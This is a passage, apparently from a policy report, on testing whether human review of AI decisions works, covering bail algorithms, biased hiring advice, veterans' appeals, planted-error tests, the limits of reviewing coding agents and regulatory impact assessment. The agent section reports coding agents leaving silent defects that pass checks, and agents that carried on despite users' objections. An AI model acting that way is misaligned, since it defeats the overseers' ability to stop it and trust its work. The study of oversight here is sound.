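A complete trial has three arms: a person decides alone, the AI decides alone, and a person reviews the AI's decisions. Comparing people working alone with people reviewing the AI shows whether introducing the AI helped. The case for requiring human review depends on what the reviewers add, which the trial measures by comparing reviewed decisions with those the AI makes alone.

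Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 benefit decisions and gets 100 wrong, while clerks working alone would get 150 wrong. In each of three offices, a different reviewer checks the tool's decisions.

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions overturned | Right decisions overturned | Override rate | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | 8.5% | 105 |
| B | 40 | 9 | 4.9% | 69 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

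Reviewer A makes fewer errors than clerks working alone, so the arrangement would look successful in a study without an AI-only arm. But A makes five more errors than the tool would have made alone. A also has the highest override rate, which an inspector might take as a sign of diligence. A and B catch the same share of the tool's mistakes, but B's office has far fewer errors because B rarely overturns a correct decision.

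If the AI is wrong with probability e, and reviewers overturn a share d of its wrong decisions and f of its right ones, then

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces errors only if reviewers overturn less than d × e / (1 − e) of the AI's right decisions, where e is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong and d is the share of those wrong decisions that reviewers correct. With e = 10% and d = 40%, reviewers must overturn fewer than 4.4% of right decisions. If a better AI is wrong only 1% of the time and d stays the same, the limit falls to 0.4%, so review becomes more likely to do harm as the AI improves.

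Reviewers may also notice a mistake but leave it uncorrected because they are short of time or fear being blamed for overruling the AI. A trial should therefore record which mistakes reviewers noticed, which decisions they overturned and whether the final decisions were right.

An experiment can sometimes include an AI-only arm without letting the AI act. If the software logs its decision before the reviewer sees it, and experts can later establish the right answer, researchers can count the errors the AI would have made alone. This doesn't work when the decision determines what anyone can later find out. If a judge denies bail, for example, no one can observe whether the defendant would have returned to court.

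### Bail decisions in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return to court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trial there, mentioned earlier, in which the judge saw an algorithm's advice in about half of 1,891 first-arrest cases, chosen effectively at random. The algorithm, a simple points system called the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score the risk that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

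An earlier version of the paper, by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), gives the number of cases in which the judge and the algorithm agreed.

| Judge's decision | Algorithm's recommendation | Cases, advice hidden | Cases, advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Release | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Release | 89 | 70 |

Showing the judge the algorithm's advice raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%, but the judge demanded cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the advice. More agreement is an improvement only if the algorithm was right in the cases where its advice changed the judge's decision.

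It is difficult to establish whether a judge made the right bail decision, because the decision determines which outcomes researchers can see. If the judge releases someone whom the police then arrest again, the mistake is visible, but if the judge demands bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, nobody finds out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Random assignment gets around the problem when comparing the judge with and without advice. Both arms should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Each of those people gets either a correct release or an unnecessary demand for bail, so

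change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

Suppose each arm has 1,000 cases and the judge releases 750 people in each. Without the advice, 180 of them are arrested again and 570 are not. With it, the figures are 170 and 580. The advice has then prevented ten wrong releases and ten unnecessary demands for bail, although the total number of unnecessary demands in each arm remains unknown. The calculation assumes that defendants don't behave differently because the judge saw a score, and that advice in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another.

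Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in wrong releases, unnecessary bail or total errors for new arrests. The estimates were fairly precise, but they come from interim data on one judge and about 40% of the enrolled cases.

The trial had no arm in which the algorithm decided alone, so the data allow only upper and lower bounds on how its errors would compare with the judge's. A simplified calculation uses the 943 cases where the judge had no advice. In 195 of them, the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended bail. If a quarter of those people were arrested again, about the average for the whole sample, the judge was wrong about 49 and the algorithm about 146, a difference of 97. In the 89 cases where only the judge wanted bail, nobody knows who was right, so the algorithm could have made anywhere from 89 fewer errors to 89 more. Over all 943 cases, then,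 the algorithm would have made between 8 and 186 more errors than the judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed their bounds by combining both arms of the experiment. They found that the algorithm alone would have demanded unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge. The judge was clearly better overall if one unnecessary bail demand is considered at least as bad as 1.78 wrong releases. At lower weights, the comparison was inconclusive. Llama 3, an open-source language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information, but it is an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

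The lottery tested whether adding AI advice improves a human decision, which leaves open whether adding a human improves an AI decision. The closest evidence comes from comparing the algorithm alone with the judge who saw its advice, and there too the judge did better at avoiding unnecessary bail. But this judge was deciding from scratch with the case in hand, which is a different job from that of a clerk who must approve hundreds of machine decisions a day.

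### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre on whether people correct for discrimination by an AI. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

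| Arm | Participants | What the AI used |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Nothing |
| "Fair" AI | 474 | Age, education, income and interview score |
| "Generic" AI | 477 | The same, plus gender and nationality |

The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants in the generic AI arm that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these participants were just as likely to follow it as those in the other arm were to follow the fair AI.

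Without an AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The generic AI turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

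The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The discriminatory AI still changed who got chosen, even though an inspector who looked at override rates would have seen plenty of independent judgement. Most participants would also have earned more money if they had followed either AI every time.

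This was an online experiment with small payments and no real jobs or loans at stake, so it was not a field trial. Its main comparison is also with people who had no AI. Participants often ignored the generic AI, so their choices may have been less discriminatory than the AI's own would have been. Researchers could check this because they know which applicant the AI preferred in every pair.

### Who gets the blame

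A change to Kentucky's bail system suggests one reason people defer to a machine. Judges there already received a risk level of low, moderate or high for each defendant. In June 2011 the state began recommending no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation did not change, so better prediction could not explain any effect of the recommendation.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used difference-in-differences to compare low- and moderate-risk cases, where judges received a recommendation of leniency, with high-risk cases, where they did not. Lenient decisions rose by 50%. The recommendation may not explain the whole rise, because the same policy ordered judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To estimate how often judges had already been using risk levels, Albright looked at cases near the boundary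 between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The estimate was about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright attributes to the recommendation alone a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions among cases near the boundary with high risk.

Albright attributes the results to liability. If a released person commits a crime, a judge who followed the state's recommendation can share the blame, while a judge who ignored it bears the blame alone. The results fit this explanation, but the study didn't measure blame, and judges may just have wanted to comply with a new state policy.

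If liability is the cause, the weakness is built into human review, because a reviewer who approves a bad AI decision can blame the AI, while one who overturns a good decision cannot. An employer could test this by telling a random half of its review teams that they are equally responsible for errors they approve and errors they introduce. Researchers would compare errors in the two groups' final decisions, because the instruction could also make reviewers overturn more correct decisions.

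### Random quality review of veterans' appeals

The largest randomized evidence on review comes from people checking other people's decisions. For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, sent a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions to a team of staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

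*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared drafts that went to review with those that did not, using data on nearly 600,000 cases. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court overturned the decision, and the estimates were precise.

The Board had been telling Congress that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate, according to *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (Stanford News, 2019). Yet the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had reported in *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) that the Board's score counted only errors that could lead the court to reverse a decision or send it back. A high score should therefore have meant that few decisions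 would fail in court.

Veterans appeal only some decisions, so the three-quarters figure does not by itself disprove the score. If they appealed 8 of every 100 decisions that passed review and the court sent back 6, the other 94 could all have been right. The randomized comparison is stronger evidence against the score, because the court would have sent back fewer of the reviewed cases if reviewers had been finding and correcting the errors that mattered to it.

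The score also implies that the review could have achieved little, since attorneys who pass 94% of drafts can improve at most the remaining 6%. Stanford News reports that the attorneys used an extremely deferential standard for what counted as an error, and that the Board's performance measures affected its funding. Finding more errors would have improved the decisions but lowered the score. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues) concludes that the Board used the programme to give Congress the appearance of accuracy. David Ames used to run the Board's quality review office.

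The comparison could miss one benefit of review. Any judge's draft could be reviewed, so if that possibility made judges more careful, it would have improved reviewed and unreviewed cases equally. A trial that varied the chance of review from judge to judge could detect this effect.

In *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the Government Accountability Office could not verify the Board's accuracy rate for two of four years, and found that the court had sent back about 80% of appealed decisions over three years. The Board now calculates the rate under written rules and tracks how often judges agree to correct errors, which they usually do. Neither change shows whether reviewers are finding the errors that matter. An organisation that grades its own reviewers of AI decisions could easily fail to check this too.

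### Planting errors to test reviewers

Planted errors can test reviewers just as planted flaws test red teams. In seeded-error testing, an outside body mixes decisions it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' ordinary work, counts how many they stop and cancels any they miss. Similarly, airport security software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener reacts.

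Suppose reviewers catch 240 of 400 planted errors, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 400) = 0.60 ± 0.048

or about 55% to 65%. That is precise enough to rule out the possibility that reviewers miss most errors. But the formula treats the 400 results as independent. If 20 reviewers each saw 20 planted errors, and the intracluster correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9 and the margin widens to about 8 points. The tester should also include difficult decisions that are right, since a reviewer who overturned everything would catch all 400 errors.

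How often researchers plant errors matters as much as how many they plant. People searching for something tend to miss a larger share of cases when those cases are rare, partly because they get used to answering "nothing there". Reviewers may catch 60% of errors when one decision in ten is wrong, but a much smaller share when one in a thousand is. In that case, a test with frequent errors will overstate how well review works in daily use.

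Testing reviewers at a realistic error rate requires many reviewed decisions. Planting 400 errors takes 4,000 decisions at a rate of one in ten, and 400,000 at one in a thousand. A smaller experiment can randomly assign reviewers to different rates, such as one in ten, one in thirty and one in a hundred, and measure how quickly detection falls as errors become rarer. Extending that trend to even rarer errors requires an assumption, but it is safer than assuming that detection stays constant.

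If frequent planted errors keep reviewers alert, an employer could also use them permanently as a safety measure. A trial of that policy should count the real errors that reviewers miss, because catching more planted errors is not useful in itself.

### Reviewing AI agents

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, make review harder because the reviewer has to judge a whole chain of work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks and failed a visible check in another third. In the rest, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke a written requirement. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

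Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor way to find bad approvals. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Stronger programmers did better, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

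Participants were also better at detecting silent defects right after a visible failure. They resolved 12 of 24 defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. Two-thirds of the agent's initial solutions in this study were faulty. If alertness fades as quickly as these results suggest, people supervising an agent that seldom fails will probably catch less than 39%.

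Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve technology workers used it and a standard display to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. They were right 77% of the time with the new interface and 73% with the standard one, a difference of two answers out of 48. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the standard one. The study is too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but a company that judged the interface by its users' confidence would be misled.

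Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, mostly at one large company. The developers rarely monitored an agent while it worked, and some treated passing tests as proof that its code was correct. Relying on tests in this way is what let the silent defects through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise agents as they run. The interviews suggest that a rule requiring such supervision would demand something few developers now do.

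People supervising an AI agent while it works also need time to intervene and working controls. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents involving agents. In 60 of them, the chance to intervene passed before anyone could use it. Another category contains 42 incidents in which someone recognised the problem but failed to regain control, most often because the agent carried on despite the user's objections. Incident collections don't show how often such failures happen, but they show that a test of human review should check whether reviewers can stop the agent as well as notice the error.

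Review also takes staff time, and systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A trial that reports only accuracy would miss this difference in review time.

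### When the trial changes the reviewer

Reviewers learn from the cases they see, so the design of a trial can alter the behaviour it is meant to measure. The judge in Dane County may have paid less attention to the advice because it came with only half of the cases. Judges in Kentucky got a recommendation in every low- and moderate-risk case, and their decisions shifted a great deal. The two places differ in many other ways, so this contrast is only suggestive.

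Raji and Liu describe two further effects. Reviewers with limited capacity may respond less to each warning as warnings become more frequent, so a trial in which the AI flags many cases can make its advice look useless. Reviewers may also trust the AI less after seeing it make mistakes. This is a problem for seeded-error testing, because planted errors lower trust and encourage checking, so reviewers may do well partly because of the test itself.

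A tester can limit how much the trial changes reviewers' behavior by telling all of them that some errors are planted, but never revealing which ones during the trial. The tester can check for a change by comparing detection in the first weeks with detection later, and by comparing reviewers' work during the trial with the employer's logs from before the announcement. If reviewers suddenly spend twice as long on each case when the trial starts, its results won't describe their normal work.

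### Should the law require a test?

Before the EU adopted its AI Act, an article in The Parliament Magazine proposed that the Act require randomized trials of human oversight. The trials would be part of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. Under the proposal, nobody should use a system in its existing form if it showed biases that human reviewers could not prevent. The Act as adopted does not require such a trial.

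The evidence supports a duty to test whether human review works, because no one could have seen the failures in hiring, programming and veterans' appeals from a document stating that a person was in charge of the final decision.

Before a product is sold, a short test with planted errors could screen out the worst designs, but testing should not stop there. The vendor would run the test with volunteers who know they are being tested, probably with many more errors than real users meet. A hospital's overworked night staff may review quite differently. The next model update could also make the result obsolete. The law should therefore require larger users, such as hospital groups and benefit agencies, to repeat the test in their own offices after each major update, with an outside body planting the errors and counting the results.

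The law would also have to specify what the test compares. A rule that reviewers must catch 60% of errors would reward those who overturn too many decisions, so the test should compare errors in the final decisions with and without the reviewer. It should also measure how well people do the job without the AI. If the AI is worse than the people it replaces and review fails to correct it, the proposal to keep it out of use makes sense. But if the AI makes fewer and less serious errors than they do, banning it because review adds nothing would give the public worse decisions.

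## Failures of regulatory impact assessment and evidence-based policy

Before a government imposes a duty on organisations, such as testing their human reviewers, it usually has to predict the costs and benefits in a regulatory impact assessment. Officials seldom check afterwards whether their predictions were right. A trial can give them better estimates, but a sound result from one place may not hold in another, and legislators may ignore the evidence.

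### How an impact assessment works

Suppose a state is considering a rule that hospitals must test their diagnostic AI after every update. The assessment has five steps:

1. The agency sets a baseline, which is a forecast of what would happen without the rule. Here it assumes that none of the state's 200 hospitals would run the tests.
2. It lists the options, such as requiring the tests everywhere, requiring them only in large hospitals, publishing guidance or doing nothing.
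3. It predicts the costs and benefits of each option. It expects testing to cost each hospital $40,000 a year and to prevent four serious errors, which it values at $15,000 each. Testing everywhere would therefore cost $8 million and bring benefits of $12 million.
4. Economists in a central office review the analysis, the public comments on it, and the agency may change the rule.
5. Some years after the rule starts, evaluators compare the forecast with what happened.

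Suppose the evaluators find that 100 of the hospitals would have run the tests anyway. The rule then cost only $4 million and brought only $6 million in benefits. The agency was right about each hospital's costs and benefits, but its estimates of both totals were twice the true figures because its baseline was wrong. The evaluators need a baseline too, because they still can't observe what would have happened without the rule.

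In the United States, presidents have required such assessments for federal rules since 1981. The White House budget office updated its guidance for agencies in November 2023 but withdrew the update in January 2025, according to Lisa Robinson of Harvard. That same month, President Trump ordered agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to make sure the savings exceed the new rule's cost. Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this effectively replaces the weighing of costs against benefits. The hospital rule would need more than $8 million of savings from other rules, and its own $12 million of benefits would not count towards those savings. The order may still encourage agencies to evaluate old rules. The Federal Reserve (2025) notes that agencies with a cost budget have a reason to look for rules with high costs and low benefits, and that evaluations after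 the fact often measure costs more accurately than forecasts do.

### Comparing forecasts with results

In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared forecasts for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules with later studies of those rules. They counted a forecast as about right if the later figure fell within the forecast's stated error range or within 25% of the forecast.

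| What the agency forecast | About right | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Agencies overestimated total costs six times as often as they underestimated them, but spending sometimes falls below the estimate because companies don't comply. After a 1976 standard for coke ovens, companies spent far less than forecast, mainly because many of them did not fully comply, so workers got less protection than predicted. An evaluator who looked only at spending would have counted the low cost in the standard's favor.

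Other forecasts were too high because people found cheaper ways to comply. American officials estimated that a strict limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers took steps to protect their herds, and only three cows had to be destroyed.

Surprises of this kind are common. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in a substantially different way than the agency had expected. Only a few of the studies provided any evidence on a rule's total cost.

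Forecasts can also be far too low. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) summarises 34 comparisons and finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. One exception was a rule that required fuel suppliers to use more biofuel. In 2013, the price of the credits that suppliers needed exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%, though this price is an upper limit on the rule's effect on fuel prices. The agency had not allowed for delays in developing advanced biofuels.

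Forecasts for a single rule can also be accurate for one pollutant and wrong for another. Researchers studied a rule on paper mills by comparing the mills it covered with mills it did not. Chloroform emissions fell by almost exactly as much as the EPA had predicted. Emissions of benzene and similar compounds fell by about half as much as predicted, and particulate emissions did not fall significantly.

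These reviews are stronger evidence that forecasts are inaccurate than that the errors usually run in one direction. Researchers study the rules for which they can find data, so power stations, which report in detail, dominate the work on costs. Rules that used market incentives, such as tradable permits, were a tiny fraction of all regulation but made up eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 comparison. Agencies overestimated the costs of seven of those eight.

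Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan the later evaluation when they adopt a rule, including what to measure and which data to collect. For an AI rule, the most urgent part of that plan is collecting baseline data before the rule starts. Companies change their testing practices every few months, and nobody will be able to reconstruct their earlier practices afterward.

### What will the EU AI Act cost?

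The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, and users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

A few months later, Benjamin Mueller of the think tank Center for Data Innovation published a much larger estimate. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) put the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Mueller drew on the Commission's own supporting study, which had calculated that compliance could add about 17% to the cost of a system.

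Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had worked on that study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They explained that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of all AI systems, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. The Act would add 17% to Europe's spending on AI if every system cost 17% more, but only 1.7% if a tenth of spending goes to high-risk systems. If the developers of those systems already do half of the required work, it would add 0.85%.

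The reply's arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the share of high-risk systems, which is uncertain. The German organisation appliedAI classified 106 business uses of AI in 2023. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share of that sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The sample does not represent the whole market, but so many unclear cases suggest that nobody could have forecast the share accurately.

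The rule also changed after the 2021 assessment, which came before ChatGPT and did not estimate the cost of the duties legislators later added for general-purpose models. The argument can't be settled yet, because the main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. Until then, a survey of what developers of these systems already do would narrow the range of cost estimates more than another cost model would.

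### From Tennessee to California

A trial can replace some of an agency's guesses with measurements, but those measurements come from particular people in a particular place. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other places, organisations, scales or times. The standard cautionary example involves schools.

In the late 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned more than 11,000 young pupils and their teachers to small classes of 13 to 17 or regular classes of 22 to 25. Test scores in the small classes were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. California cited such evidence in 1996 when it began paying schools to cut classes for the same ages from about 30 pupils to 20 or fewer.

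California's policy differed from the treatment tested in Tennessee. Its new small classes were nearly as big as Tennessee's regular ones, and no arm of Tennessee's trial had classes of 30. California also made the change on a larger scale. Teaching the same children in classes of 20 instead of 30 takes 50% more teachers, and California tried to find them almost at once. The share of teachers in these grades without full credentials rose from about 2% to more than 12% within two years. Tennessee had needed so few extra teachers that its trial could not reveal this problem.

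Nearly every California school joined the class size reduction programme quickly, which left hardly any comparison group. The official evaluation, Bohrnstedt and Stecher's *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (2002), could not determine the effect on achievement. Jepsen and Rivkin's *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (2009) later used differences in enrolment to separate the effect of class size from that of teachers' experience and certification. Smaller classes raised scores, as the Tennessee result had suggested, but the influx of inexperienced, uncertified teachers offset part of the gain, especially in schools with many poor and minority pupils. The Tennessee result did not show how a statewide programme would affect the supply of teachers.

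A law requiring audits of all AI products would have a similar effect on the supply of auditors. Researchers running a trial with 80 products can hire the best people available, as they did in the Kenyan inspection trial. A national mandate might require thousands of auditors in its first year, and many would be new to the job. Researchers can make the trial more realistic by drawing its auditors at random from everyone who would qualify under the law. They would still miss the decline in quality from hiring everybody at once. A regulator could watch for that by phasing in the mandate and rechecking the work of new auditors.

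Effects can also change over time. The Tennessee pupils' advantage in test scores shrank after they returned to regular classes, so a follow-up a few years later would have made the programme look weak. But Dynarski, Hyman and Schanzenbach (2013) found that pupils from the small classes were 2.7 percentage points more likely to go to college. An AI trial that counts flaws for only three months could likewise miss habits that prevent them for years.

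### The trials nobody sees

Even a representative trial misleads if people hear about it only because it succeeded. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) measured how much difference this makes for nudges, which are small changes such as a reworded letter that encourages people to claim a benefit. It compared trials in academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies.

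Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in journals, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' complete records. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest.

Small samples make the problem worse because only a lucky result from a small trial can reach statistical significance. Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up by 2 points and each trial has a standard error of 2 points. A result is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 2 = 3.92 points, which happens in about 17% of trials. If journals publish only those, the average published effect is

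2 + 2 × φ(0.96) / 0.1685 ≈ 5.0 points

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Readers would think the nudge two and a half times as effective as it is, although every researcher ran an honest trial. With samples 16 times as large, the standard error would fall to 0.5 points. About 98% of trials would be significant, and the published average would be 2.03 points.

Evidence on AI oversight is at risk of the same bias, since few organisations can supply a large sample and vendors of monitoring tools have a reason to publish only their successes. A government that relies on such evidence should ask for the results of every trial of a product, including unfinished ones, and give little weight to one impressive result from a handful of teams.

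### The conditions a result depends on

Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, make the more general objection that a good trial shows a treatment worked, on average, for the people or organisations in it, but not that it will work elsewhere. The effect depends on what they call support factors, other conditions that must also be present. Smaller classes, for example, help only if there are enough qualified teachers and classrooms. Randomization balances these factors between the arms of a trial but does not reveal what they are.

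Suppose an audit prevents two incidents a year at a company with engineers free to make repairs, and none at a company without them. If p is the share of companies that have such engineers, then

average effect = p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0

Suppose an audit prevents an average of two incidents at companies with a particular feature and none at other companies. It would then prevent an average of 1.6 incidents per company in a trial where 80% of companies have the feature, but only 0.4 in an industry where 20% do. Repeating the trial with more companies in the same 80/20 mix would make the 1.6 estimate more precise, but no more useful to that industry.

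Supporters of trials reply that experiments can find the support factors. In this example, researchers could record which companies had spare engineers, estimate the effect separately for companies with and without them, and recalculate the average for any industry. They could also randomize the factor itself. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) randomized whether a charity or the government ran a programme that gave schools an extra teacher on a temporary contract. The programme raised test scores when the charity ran it and had no effect when the government did. An earlier trial had involved only a charity, so it could not have revealed this difference.

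Another method is to test one step of the mechanism instead of the whole policy. *Mechanism Experiments and Policy Evaluations* (Ludwig, Kling and Mullainathan, 2011) gives the example of the "broken windows" theory that visible disorder encourages serious crime. Researchers could test it by leaving damaged cars in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, without changing how anyone is policed. If crime did not rise, a policing strategy built on the theory would lose its main justification. An AI regulator could similarly test whether engineers repair more flaws when audit reports go to the board. If they don't, sending the reports to boards will probably not help much in other companies either.

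Repeating a trial in many places can still give unrepresentative results if the places volunteer. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, analysed 111 randomized trials of letters that compared households' energy use with their neighbours'. Predictions based on detailed household data from the first ten trials considerably overstated the savings in the next 101. The utilities that adopted the programme early tended to serve environmentally minded areas, where customers responded more strongly.

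Deaton and Cartwright are therefore right that a trial's average effect does not by itself predict a policy's effect elsewhere, but this is a reason to design trials differently. Three audit trials that deliberately included small companies, reluctant companies and companies with weak engineering teams would better predict the effects of a mandate than ten trials at companies that volunteered.

### When the AI changes during the trial

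In AI, conditions can change before a trial ends. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had experience running trials that measure how access to AI affects human performance. They discussed 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, six of them on biology or biological risk. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company. None of the studies examined oversight rules, but trials of those rules would face several of the same difficulties.

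One interviewee, who worked on a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had started refusing many more requests. The provider had updated it under the same name, and the researchers could no longer get the old version. According to Paskov and colleagues, the comparison between the arms can remain fair if an update reaches everyone at once, but it then measures the effect of a changing product. They add that an update can bias the comparison if it reaches some participants before others.

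Both problems are easy to reproduce in a trial of audits. Suppose audits prevent two incidents a year with an old model and none with its successor, and the switch comes halfway through a one-year trial. The researchers will report that audits prevent one incident a year, which is true of neither model. Now suppose instead that audits do nothing, but that the new model cuts the rate of serious failures from 6% to 4%. If 80% of audited products have switched when the graders take their sample and only 50% of the others have, the audited products will look better by

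(0.8 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.6 percentage points

Such a gap could also be a real effect of the audits, if audited vendors switched model versions sooner because of what the auditor found. The analyst therefore shouldn't simply adjust for the model version. The analyst can tell the two explanations apart by recording when and why each vendor switched.

Comparison groups are also becoming harder to keep free of AI. A patient in a drug trial's control group can rarely obtain the drug, as one interviewee observed, but a participant told not to use AI can open a chatbot on a phone. In a trial of human review, if 30% of the reviewers in the "person alone" arm secretly consult a chatbot, that arm measures something between unaided and assisted work. The interviewees suggested restricting laptops, monitoring participants and letting them admit to cheating after the study without penalty.

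People who have used AI for six months get more out of it than beginners, so two identical trials half a year apart may produce different results although neither is wrong. One interviewee complained that readers confuse how well people can use a model today with how well they will use it after years of practice. Practice could make human review worse, because it may make reviewers more willing to approve everything rather than faster at spotting errors.

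The most direct remedy the interviewees proposed is for providers to keep a fixed version of the model available until the study ends. This suits a short test of whether a reviewer can detect planted errors, but it is much less suitable for a trial of a legal duty, because the duty will apply to products that keep changing. In such a trial, researchers should let the updates happen and report the effect before and after each major one. If an audit rule works through three successive models, there is some reason to expect it to work with the fourth.

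### Evidence that cannot change the decision

Underhill's *Broken Experimentation, Sham Evidence-Based Policy* describes several ways a government can run a relevant, well-designed trial and still learn nothing from it.

The simplest failure is bad timing. American states may test changes to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, if they evaluate the results. For years, their reports reached the federal agency long after it had renewed its approval of the changes. Many evaluations also had no control group or too small a sample. In 2014 the agency began to insist on independent evaluators and control groups.

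Legislators have also blocked, or tried to block, further trials of programmes after disliking earlier results. A randomized evaluation of Upward Bound, which helps poor students prepare for college, found no detectable effect on graduation or college enrolment. In 2008 Congress barred federal funding for a second trial. In 2017 another trial found that a school voucher programme in Washington, D.C. had harmed the pupils who received vouchers. A week later, Congress proposed banning further randomized trials of the programme while continuing to fund the vouchers. The official reason for the ban was that no child should miss out by being in a control group, but Underhill does not think the timing was a coincidence.

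Politicians who want to avoid a decision can keep experimenting. Underhill calls it terminal experimentation when a programme remains a pilot for years because its opponents or defenders keep insisting that the evidence is uncertain. A voluntary scheme of AI audits could continue this way, with a new pilot each year and no date for deciding whether to make audits compulsory.

The opposite abuse is to conclude too much from one failure. Studies have repeatedly found that D.A.R.E., a drug-education programme for schools, does not reduce drug use. That is a good reason to spend the money on another kind of prevention, but a government that wanted to cut spending could cite the findings to justify abolishing prevention altogether. If a trial found that one type of AI audit prevented no incidents, opponents of regulation could similarly cite it as evidence against audits in general.

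### Targets that agencies choose for themselves

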